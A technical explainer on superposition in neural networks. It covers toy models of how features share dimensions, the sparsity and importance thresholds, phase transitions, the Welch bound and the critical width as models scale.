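# Superposition in neural networks: how representation changes with width, sparsity and model scale

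## What are features, sparsity, width and superposition?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by letting their representations overlap. It is a topic in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The standard account is *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained networks small enough to draw and examined how the overlaps formed.

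A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation vector. The length of this list is the layer's width, written m, which ranges from a few hundred in the smallest language models to thousands in large ones. Geometrically, the activation vector is an arrow in m-dimensional space.

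A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a token naming a particular famous person or a clause describing music. Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's activations. If each feature i has strength xᵢ and direction vector Wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … A feature can be read back by taking the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's direction, which measures how far the activation vector points that way.

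### The linear representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. This arithmetic is unreliable, however. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of such analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one (Lee, Canby and colleagues, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

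The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term, and Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers using it in 2025, up from two in 2022. A decent argument for the hypothesis is that most of a network's computation consists of matrix multiplications, with simple nonlinear steps in between, so a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. Most other arrangements would take several layers to decode.

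In its strong form, the hypothesis says that every feature a network uses is a direction, but there are counterexamples. Some transformers arrange the days of the week around a circle, and one older kind of network encodes a token's position in concentric shells. Most researchers rely on the weak form, which says only that some features are directions. This is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify one feature, model, layer and dataset. Their example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello, whose directions matched a description of the board by current player and opponent, but not by white and black. A linear readout was 99% accurate at telling the current player's stones from the opponent's, but only 62–75% accurate at telling white stones from black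 ones.

### Neurons and the residual stream

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain blocks that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the activation vector separately. One such function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Treating each coordinate separately makes the coordinate axes different from other directions, so features have some reason to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word "neuron" for them. Features often fail to line up anyway, which produces polysemantic neurons that each respond to several unrelated features. Superposition would explain this, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent more than one.

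After considering two alternatives, *Toy Models of Superposition* defines a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to representing. The paper acknowledges that this definition is slightly circular. The definition also relies on a guess that features will stop sharing neurons once a network is large enough.

The residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds its results to, has no neurons in this sense. Layers read and write it through matrices that training can set freely. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted these matrices to compensate, the network would compute exactly the same function in different coordinates, so no single coordinate should mean anything in particular.

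Trained models depart from this a little. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model of width 1,280 and found extreme values in 20 to 60 coordinates of a typical layer. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates coordinate by coordinate, but they did not claim to have proved it. Models they trained with random rotations inserted performed just as well, which suggests that the special coordinates are a side effect the model doesn't need.

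*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model of width 512. The copies had much the same features, but their coordinates differed by what looked like a random rotation. A tool fitted to one copy failed badly on another until a corrective rotation aligned the activations. This is one independent researcher's result on small models, but it is what the freedom to rotate would lead one to expect.

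### Three features in a plane

A space of m dimensions has room for exactly m directions at right angles to one another. A feature has a dedicated direction if that direction is at right angles to every other feature's, and it can then be read back cleanly. A network that needs to represent more than m features must either drop some or let their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature disturbs the readings of features whose directions overlap with its own.

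The smallest instructive case has three features in two dimensions, represented by arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −½, so a feature of strength 1 adds −½ to the reading of each of the other two. The table gives the readings for a few inputs, before and after a ReLU.

| Strengths of features 1, 2 and 3 | Readings | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
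| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, ½, 0 | ¾, 0, −¾ | ¾, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When three features are represented by evenly spaced directions in two dimensions and only one is active, the ReLU removes the interference and the reading is perfect. When two are active, both are read at half strength if they are equally strong, but if one is less than half as strong as the other, it is read as zero. When all three are active at full strength, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input. No method of reading the vector can recover the strengths in every case, because strengths of ½, ½, 0 and of 1, 1, ½ produce the same vector.

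How much interference between features matters depends on how often they are active together. If a feature is active with probability p, its sparsity is 1 − p. When three independent features are each active half the time, two or more of them are active together on half of all inputs. At p = 0.01, this happens on about three inputs in ten thousand, and when at least one feature is active, the reading is exact about 99% of the time. Many features of real text are plausibly rare. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King.

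Features can also interfere less in a wide layer than in a plane. Only m directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. According to the theory in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a single layer can hold a number of sparse features that is exponential in its number of neurons, and later layers can still read them easily. Training may not reach that capacity. Two random directions at width 1,280 typically overlap by about 0.03 (one divided by the square root of m), compared with ½ in the triangle. But a real network probably has many features active at once, and small errors add up. Fifty active features of strength 1, each overlapping a given direction by 0.03 with a random sign, produce a false reading of about 0.2.

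### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues turned this picture into a network that learns its own arrangement. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and column i is the direction Wᵢ of feature i. The vector h plays the part of the activation vector. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same matrix turned on its side, takes the dot product of h with every feature direction at once, and b is a list of n adjustable numbers, the biases, which shift the readings up or down before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to make the following error small:

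L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which sets how heavily mistakes on that feature count. In one of the first experiments n was 20, m was 5, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. After training, the length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if the network has dropped it. The dot products of Wᵢ with the other columns show whether the direction of feature i overlaps with those of other features.

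The ReLU makes it useful for features to share dimensions. Without it, the readings of −½ in the triangle would count as errors on every active input, and the triangle would at best tie with keeping two features and dropping the third. A model with no ReLU always keeps the m most important features, however sparse the data. Negative biases help with positive overlaps. For example, five directions spread evenly around a circle overlap their neighbours by about +0.31, and a negative bias can push the resulting false readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. With the ReLU, a feature can be dropped, given its own direction or stored in superposition, and the switches between these outcomes are abrupt.

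Each part of the toy model has a counterpart in a language model. The input x corresponds to the activations of an imaginary, much larger network with one neuron for every feature. The matrix W represents how earlier layers write features into the residual stream, h represents the stream, and Wᵀ, b and the ReLU together represent a later layer that reads from it. A feature's importance corresponds to how much it helps the language model predict text, and p corresponds to how often it occurs in the text.

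The toy model is much simpler than a real language model. It has a single hidden layer and no attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between tokens. It learns to copy its input, whereas a language model predicts the next token. In the basic set-up its features are independent, while real features tend to occur together, as fur, ears and eyes do. In a real model, nobody knows what all the features are or how many there are, which is the main difficulty. The paper that introduced the toy model says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Theoretical work still relies heavily on the toy model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses it with 10,000 equally important features.

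### Three tools that rely on directions

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activation vectors to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true. It consists of one direction and a threshold, and it detects the property when an activation vector's dot product with the direction is above the threshold. If the property does not lie along a direction, the probe can miss it even if the model represents it well. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

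A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards or away from a concept. A common way to compute one is to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This method relies on the assumption that activations lie further along a single direction when more of the concept is present, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats the linear representation hypothesis as the basis for steering.

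A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its middle layer has many more neurons than the layer it describes (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026), and training pushes most of those neurons to zero on any given input. In the toy model's terms, it tries to recover W and x from h alone, so it relies on activations being sparse sums of fixed directions. A well-known direction found this way, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it steered the model's output towards the bridge.

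A probe, steering vector or sparse autoencoder that works in one model may not work in the next. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe doesn't change while researchers gather evidence about it. Language models get replaced, and each new one has new activation spaces. Size is one of the things that changes. A wider network might give dedicated directions to features that overlap in a smaller one, but it may also represent more features and stay just as crowded. Do networks change the way they store features as they grow? If they do, would tools set up on small models give misleading results on large ones?

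## When does a small network give a feature its own direction?

In the toy model, a feature gets its own direction when it is important enough and active often enough that sharing the direction would increase the loss more than dropping another feature would. Elhage and colleagues first showed this with a network that compressed five features of differing importance into a layer of width two.

When every feature was active on every input, training gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and left out the other three. When each feature was active on only 20% of inputs (a sparsity of 80%), the network represented four features in two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, the network represented all five features, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

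Antipodal pairs add little loss because the ReLU removes their interference unless both partners are active. Neighbours in a pentagon overlap positively, so the network also needs negative biases. These increase the loss, so the network formed pentagons only at the higher sparsity.

Larger toy models behaved much the same way. With 20 features and a width of five, the least important features went into superposition first as sparsity rose, and the most important kept dedicated directions the longest. With 80 features and a width of 20, the model showed essentially the same pattern at a larger scale.

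### Two features competing for one dimension

In those models many features change at once, so Elhage and colleagues isolated a single choice by training networks with two features and a width of one. Call the features A and B. Feature A always has importance 1. Feature B, the "extra" feature, has an importance I between 0.1 and 10, and both features are active with the same probability p, which ranges from 1 down to 0.01. The matrix W is now just two numbers, and there are three natural ways to set them:

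- W = [1, 0] represents A and drops B.
- W = [0, 1] drops A and gives B the dimension to itself.
- W = [1, −1] stores both as an antipodal pair.

For each combination of I and p they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the other nine. They also calculated the loss of each of the three arrangements and mapped which was lowest. The trained and calculated maps both had three regions with sharp borders. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* repeated the exercise without biases. Its trained map was noisier than its calculated one, but the two were fairly similar.

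If the biases are held at zero, the network's output for a dropped feature is always zero. An active feature's strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3. Dropping B therefore gives an average error of Ip/3, and dropping A gives p/3.

If the network stores both, h = x_A − x_B, and the readings are ReLU(x_A − x_B) and ReLU(x_B − x_A). Both readings are exact if only one feature is active. If both are active with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the readings are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, each is wrong by the smaller strength, and the square of that strength averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the average error is p²(1 + I)/6.

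If B is no more important than A, the only rival to sharing is dropping B. Sharing has the lower loss when

p²(1 + I)/6 < Ip/3, which means p < 2I/(1 + I).

For I = 0.1, the boundary is at p ≈ 0.18.

| Probability that each feature is active | Loss if the network drops B | Loss if A and B share | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.0018 | Share |
| 0.18 | 0.0061 | 0.0061 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.0167 | 0.0458 | Drop B |

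The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p². So however unimportant B is, it is worth storing once features are sparse enough. A feature with a hundredth of A's importance is stored once p falls below about 2%.

If B is more important than A, sharing is better when p < 2/(1 + I). At I = 10 the boundary is again 0.18, and for any p above that, the network gives the dimension to B alone and does not represent A. At equal importance, sharing is better for every p below 1.

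These sums agree with the general form of the loss in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which groups inputs by how many features are active. For two features, the loss is L = (1 − p)²L₀ + p(1 − p)L₁ + p²L₂, where L₀, L₁ and L₂ are the errors with zero, one and two features active. For the antipodal pair, L₀ and L₁ are zero and L₂ is (1 + I)/6.

The actual toy model also has trainable biases, so when it drops B it can output B's average value, p/2, instead of zero. This reduces the loss from dropping B from Ip/3 to I(p/3 − p²/4). If the antipodal pair keeps its biases at zero, the boundary moves to p = 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 for I = 0.1. A small positive bias would also lower the pair's loss, but only by about half a percent near this boundary. The change is larger when the features are equally important. Sharing then gives the lower loss only up to about p = 0.57, instead of up to p = 1.

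With a third feature and a second dimension, B can have its own direction while the other two features form an antipodal pair. If those two each have importance 1, pairing them gives a loss of p²/3, whereas pairing B with one of them gives a loss of p²(1 + I)/6. So in the zero-bias calculation, B gets its own direction at any sparsity whenever it is more important than the other two. If it is less important, it either shares a dimension or isn't represented, with the same boundary as before. Elhage and colleagues compared these arrangements in a second map, but left out the triangle, in which all three features overlap.

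### Why the change is abrupt

The loss from dropping B grows linearly with p, while the loss from sharing grows quadratically. The two curves cross at the boundary, so the lowest achievable loss is continuous there, but its slope changes suddenly. For I below 1, the slope is 2I/3 just below the boundary and I/3 just above it. The best value of B's weight also jumps between −1 and 0. Physicists call this kind of change a first-order phase transition, and melting ice is an example.

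The three candidate arrangements are a simplification, because the weights need not be exactly 0, 1 or −1. If we keep A's weight at 1 and the biases at zero but let B's weight take any value, the boundary for I = 0.1 moves to about p = 0.20. B's weight still jumps there, but by less, from 0 to about −0.67.

Elhage and colleagues found a similar switch in the pentagon. They trained models of width two on five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and then varied how often one of them was active. The other four directions gradually moved away from that feature's direction as it became more common and toward it as it became rarer. Once the feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon abruptly gave way to two antipodal pairs, and the models no longer represented the rare feature. The loss curves of the two arrangements crossed at that point.

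Training has trouble moving a network from one arrangement to another because it changes the weights in small steps, and the arrangements in between can be worse than both. To get clean results, the researchers had to train each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

### Fractions of a dimension

"Superposition" covers everything between dropping a feature and giving it a dedicated direction, and some of these arrangements are more crowded than others. To measure the crowding, Elhage and colleagues defined the dimensionality of feature i:

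Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here |Wᵢ| is the length of the feature's direction vector, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector rescaled to length one. The sum runs over all features, including i itself, and grows as more features overlap with feature i. A feature with a dedicated direction has dimensionality 1, and a dropped feature counts as 0. In a pentagon, a feature overlaps with two others by 0.31 and with two by −0.81, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, which corresponds to five features sharing two dimensions equally.

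| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated direction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

To see which of these arrangements training produces, they trained models of width 30 on 400 equally important features, varying the sparsity. As features got rarer, the average share of a dimension per represented feature stuck at 1 and then at 1/2, where it stayed over a wide range of sparsity, rather than shrinking smoothly. At 1/2, a model of width 30 holds 60 features in 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at the fractions in the table.

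The Thomson problem in chemistry is to find how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Minimising the toy model's loss becomes a version of this problem if the represented features all have length one, the biases are zero and only one feature is active at a time. Many of the best arrangements consist of smaller ones at right angles to each other, so features in separate groups don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions split into a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. The three features in the triangle get 2/3 of a dimension each and the two in the pair get 1/2 each, rather than all five getting 3/5.

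In this experiment, the number of features the model represented per dimension depended on sparsity and hardly at all on the layer's width. As long as there were many more features than dimensions, doubling the width doubled the number of features represented. A larger network therefore doesn't necessarily represent fewer features per dimension, though this result depends on having a large supply of equally important features.

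### Does training reach the best arrangement?

Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities of individual features jumped between values during training, and that the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied these jumps in a case simple enough for exact calculation, with six equally important features, a width of two, and exactly one feature active on each input, which is the limit of extreme sparsity.

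They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. If a polygon has fewer corners than there are features, the network drops the remaining ones. According to their formulas, these are the losses for some of the arrangements:

| Arrangement | Features represented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | 0.111 |
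| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with the dropped feature's bias set to its average value | 5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 |

The hexagon has the lowest loss of the four, because representing all six features imperfectly gives a lower loss than representing five of them better. Its arrows have length 1.32 and its biases are −0.62, so the network reads any strength below about 0.35 as zero. Features stronger than about 0.71 also cause false readings of their neighbours.

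In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues started the network near a square and trained it on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, at values matching the losses of known critical points, and then fell suddenly. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon, and then to a pentagon with the adjusted bias. Another 400 runs, started from more varied positions, showed similar plateaus. Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon, though they say it may happen rarely.

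They also used Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, to work out which arrangements are most probable given the training data. With little data, simpler arrangements are more probable even if their loss is higher. Their theory predicted that the hexagon would become more probable than the pentagon at about 600 examples, and in their simulations this happened between 600 and 700. So training on 1,000 examples stopped at the pentagon even though the hexagon was already more probable.

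This may explain why, as Elhage and colleagues report, their models do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon. Calculating the best arrangement is therefore not enough to predict what a trained network will do. However, six features in a plane is close to the smallest version of the problem, and the researchers chose the square starting point to make the steps easy to see. Larger layers may offer more ways out of a poor arrangement.

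### Dividing up a fixed capacity

Comparing candidate arrangements one by one becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the problem as dividing a budget of capacity among features. A feature's capacity, which is the same quantity as its dimensionality, lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all the features add up to at most the width of the layer.

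The loss is lowest when moving a little capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it. So a little extra capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature in superposition. A feature gets a whole dimension if, when it already has nearly all of one, giving it more capacity still reduces the loss more than giving that capacity to other features. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would reduce the loss more when given to another feature.

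Whether features share dimensions therefore depends on how the benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. If returns diminish, it is best to spread capacity across features. If returns increase, half a dimension is worth less than half as much as a whole one, so it is best to give each feature a full dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues calculated where the switch between the two falls in a different toy model, whose task is to compute a weighted sum of the squares of its inputs. The switch depends on the kurtosis of the features, which is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. A feature that is active with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when active, has a kurtosis of 9/(5p). Returns diminish when the kurtosis is above 3, so sharing requires p to be below 0.6.

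Their formulas also show how the boundary changes with sparsity. Suppose there are six features and three dimensions, and five features have importance 1. The table shows what happens to the sixth.

| Probability that each feature is active | Network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below | Sixth feature gets its own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 1 | 1 |
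| 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 2.3 |

With dense features, the sixth feature jumps from no dimension to a whole one as its importance passes 1. With sparse features, its capacity rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over a range of importance. The top of that range never exceeds 2.5, however sparse the features are, so a feature more than 2.5 times as important as the rest always gets its own dimension.

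The smooth rise differs from the jumps in the two-feature calculation because the models are different. Scherlis and colleagues also trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and found a large region in which a feature's capacity stayed close to 1/2, as it would in an antipodal pair. With six features in three dimensions, that model kept features in superposition even when they were orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with six features in five dimensions it did not.

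The boundary therefore depends on the network's task and how we score its errors, as well as on importance and sparsity. *alternative models of superposition*, a LessWrong post, describes a toy model whose loss counts only errors on active features, so false readings of inactive ones are not penalized. Dozens of features then fit into two dimensions. The post is based on about 30 hours' work, and its authors say they are not confident in the findings, but more crowding is unsurprising when the loss ignores most of the interference.

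### Dedicated neurons

The middle layer in these storage experiments has no activation function, so it has no neurons, like the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer. They used ten features and five neurons. For each sparsity level, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss.

When the probability p that a feature was active was at least 0.5, each neuron represented a single feature. When p was between about 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. When p was below about 0.08, every neuron was polysemantic, and when it was below about 0.04, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. One weakness of this model is that copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer, and training tends to find ways around the ReLU.

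They therefore had another model compute the absolute value of each feature, a task that does need the ReLU. Features could now be negative, and the obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. The model had 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by that method, but it was given 100 features, each 0.8 times as important as the one before. At p = 0.3 each neuron still served a single feature. At p = 0.03 a few neurons each served many unimportant features, while the neurons for the most important features mostly remained dedicated. At p = 0.001 all the neurons were highly polysemantic. This suggests that networks can calculate with features in superposition as well as store them. It also shows that one layer can contain both dedicated and polysemantic neurons, as layers in some real networks appear to.

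### What Elhage and colleagues could not conclude

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the polygon structure seems "too elegant to be true", and that there is a good chance it is at least partly peculiar to their toy model. The neatest results come from features that are independent, equally important and equally rare. Features in real networks almost certainly differ in all these respects, and the researchers said they were far from a comprehensive theory of such features. The pentagon experiment gave them some hope that real arrangements are distorted versions of the regular ones, but it varied only one of the five features.

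They also left open whether a useful language model could do without superposition. Because the boundaries are sharp, they thought every model might have a regime with no superposition, rather than overlap that can only shrink towards zero without reaching it. In the toy models they could reach this regime by penalizing the middle layer's activations, but this raised the loss. They expected a real model with a fixed number of neurons to perform much worse without superposition, because many features of language are very rare and superposition lets the model keep them.

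We cannot directly apply the formula p < 2I/(1 + I) to a language model, because we don't know how important or frequent its features are. The formula also describes two features competing for one dimension, whereas a feature in a language model may compete with many thousands of others for thousands of dimensions.

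## What happens at the boundary when there are thousands of features?

With thousands of features, the toy model has a critical width, written m*. The network represents only some features when it is narrower than m* and all of them, still with overlapping directions, when it is wider. Guo and colleagues described this transition in September 2026 by training the toy model on far more features than Elhage and colleagues had used, and developed a theory of the width at which it occurs.

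### Ten thousand identical features

The main experiment has n = 10,000 equally important features, each active on p = 0.5% of inputs, so an average input has E = pn = 50 active features. Active features have strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, averaging 1. Guo and colleagues kept all of this fixed, varied the width m, and trained each network for 30,000 steps. Where they repeated a run with ten random seeds, the results differed too little to show on their plots.

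After training, the lengths of the feature vectors in narrow networks fell into two groups, one close to zero and the other of order one. The features are statistically identical, so the data don't determine which ones the network drops. In wide networks, all 10,000 vectors had nearly the same length. The critical width is the smallest width at which the two groups have merged.

To count the represented features without choosing a cut-off for "close to zero", they used the formula

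r = (Σᵢ |Wᵢ|²)² / Σᵢ |Wᵢ|⁴

If 4,000 vectors have length 1 and the other 6,000 have length 0, then r is 4,000 and r/n is 0.4. Physicists call a quantity like r/n an order parameter, because you can determine which phase a system is in from its value. The ratio is below 1 when representation is partial and equal to 1 when it is full. In the trained networks, r/n rose steadily with width until it reached 1.

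### Where the critical width comes from

The critical width comes from comparing the error of dropping a feature with the error of representing it. Dropping a feature gives an average error of about p times the average square of the feature's strength. This product is 4p/3, or 0.0067 in the main experiment, and doesn't depend on the width.

Crosstalk is the combined interference from all the other active features when one represented feature is read. Suppose the network represents r features, of which about pr are active at once. Each active feature adds an error equal to its strength times its overlap with the feature being read. These overlaps have mixed signs and an average square of about 1/m, so the crosstalk has a variance of about (4/3)pr/m, which increases with the number of represented features and decreases with the width m.

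Crosstalk could do most of its damage on the 99.5% of inputs where a given feature is inactive, because any positive reading there is false. The network suppresses these false readings with a negative bias. According to the theory, the best bias is about √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations of the crosstalk, using natural logarithms, which is 3.3 standard deviations here. But the bias also lowers the reading when the feature really is active. The network partly makes up for this by lengthening the vectors, though a single adjustment can't correct weak and strong features alike. The error that remains, per represented feature, is about

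(2/3) p² (r/m) log(1/p)

Adding up the represented and dropped features gives the total error:

r × (2/3) p² (r/m) log(1/p) + (n − r) × (4/3) p

The first term grows with the square of r, because each extra feature adds crosstalk to all the others. The saving from dropping fewer features grows only in proportion to r. The total is therefore lowest at r = m / (p log(1/p)), unless this exceeds n, in which case the network represents everything. Setting r equal to n gives the critical width:

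m* = pn log(1/p) = E log(n/E)

| Number of features (n) | Average number active (E) | E log(n/E) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 265 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 460 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 380 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 495 |

The critical width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many exist. If E stays at 50, a hundred times as many features require less than twice the width. (The last two rows are extrapolations, since the largest networks that Guo and colleagues trained had 65,536 features.)

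The boundary falls at the critical width, which is twice the width where representing a feature and dropping it give the same loss. For E = 50, the two losses are equal at a width of about 132. The factor of two arises because a newly represented feature has errors of its own and also adds to the errors of every other feature.

These numbers are right only up to a constant factor. With 50 active features, the networks that Guo and colleagues count as fully representing start at a width of 350, about a third above the formula's 265. The derivation assumes that crosstalk is small compared with feature strengths, but at a width of 265 its standard deviation would be about 0.5, half the average strength. The formula also predicts a larger critical width when feature strengths vary more, while the trained networks had a smaller one. A numerical version of the theory without these shortcuts predicts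 the correct direction. The formula is most useful for predicting how the boundary moves with E and n, where it matched the experiments well.

### Why there is no jump

In the two-feature network, the weight of the less important feature jumped at the boundary. In the large network, each feature still tends to be either represented or not, because the vector lengths form two separate groups. But one feature is a ten-thousandth of the total, and representing each additional feature slightly reduces the benefit of representing the next. The best number of features to represent therefore rises gradually as the network widens, and r/n reaches 1 without a jump. Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous.

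The approximate formula shows the same thing in the loss. Let L₀ be the loss of a network that drops every feature. The lowest loss is L₀(1 − m/(2m*)) below the critical width m* and L₀ × m*/(2m) above it. At m = m*, the two expressions have the same value, L₀/2, and the same slope, but different curvature. In the two-feature case, the slope changed suddenly, which made that transition first-order.

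A sharp transition exists only in the limit where E and m are large and n is much larger still. In a finite network, one regime gives way to the other over a narrow range of widths. Guo and colleagues used their maps only to see how the critical point moves, not to locate it precisely.

### How small can the overlaps be?

The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974 in a paper about correlations between signals, limits how nearly perpendicular a set of directions can be. For n arrows of length one in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between different arrows is at least

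(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

The bound follows from a table of the dot products between all the arrows, with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. Because the arrows lie in m dimensions, the table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which measure how much the arrows spread along m perpendicular directions. These also add up to n. The squares of all the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues, and that sum is at least n²/m, the value it takes when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) other entries gives the bound.

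For three arrows in a plane, the bound is 1/4. Its square root is 1/2, so the triangle from the first section is as spread out as three arrows can be. The next table gives the square root of the bound for 10,000 features at several widths. The last column gives the standard deviation of the crosstalk if the network represented every feature and 50 were active.

| Width | Smallest possible typical overlap | Crosstalk with 50 active features |
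|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.81 |
| 350 | 0.053 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

At a width of 100, the crosstalk would be nearly as large as the average feature strength of 1, so dropping many features is better. At a width of 1,000, the crosstalk is about a quarter of the average strength, and a negative bias can remove most of the false readings.

With thousands of features, arranging their directions carefully does little to reduce the overlaps between them. Random directions have a typical overlap of 0.100 at width 100 and 0.032 at width 1,000, and even a perfect arrangement reduces these overlaps by only about 0.5% and 5%, respectively. Dropping some features also barely reduces the overlaps between the rest, but it helps because fewer of the represented features are active at the same time.

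Trained networks get close to the bound. Guo and colleagues trained a variant whose vectors all had to have the same length, and the average squared overlap matched the bound in every case they tested. Training could not reduce the variance of the crosstalk further, but it could still change the shape of its distribution. In wider networks, large positive errors became rarer than a bell curve predicts, while large negative ones, which the ReLU removes on inactive features, became more common. The theory assumes a bell curve, so it slightly overestimates the loss.

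A set of arrows reaches the bound on the average squared overlap when it forms a tight frame, meaning that the arrows spread equally in every direction of the space. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, found signs of such frames across 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally important features and widths from 16 to 512. In nearly every run, the sum of the features' dimensionalities was close to the width, so the networks were using almost all their capacity. They also proved that if a network uses its full capacity, its features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame. The antipodal pairs, triangles and pentagons of the small models are examples of such groups. At high sparsity, the networks used slightly less than their full capacity, and a few features spread over several subspaces. Ivanov and colleagues checked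 the assumption that networks use their full capacity only in toy models.

The details of the arrangement seem to matter little in large networks. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained toy models with up to 8,192 identical features and found that three numbers determined the loss: how strongly each feature contributes to its own reading, the bias, and the size of the crosstalk. They then built weights by hand to minimise the crosstalk. When plotted, these weights look like a woven rug, unlike the noisy weights of a trained network, but they gave essentially the same loss.

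### Superposition on both sides

In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, superposition was not a symptom of the network being too narrow, and widening the network did not remove it or give each feature its own dimension.

Superposition was present on both sides of the boundary. The number of represented features r exceeded the width m at every width tested, including in the narrow networks that dropped most features. As in the two-feature network, storing one more rare feature opposite an existing one adds far less error than dropping it, so an arrangement without overlap is never the best for rare, independent features.

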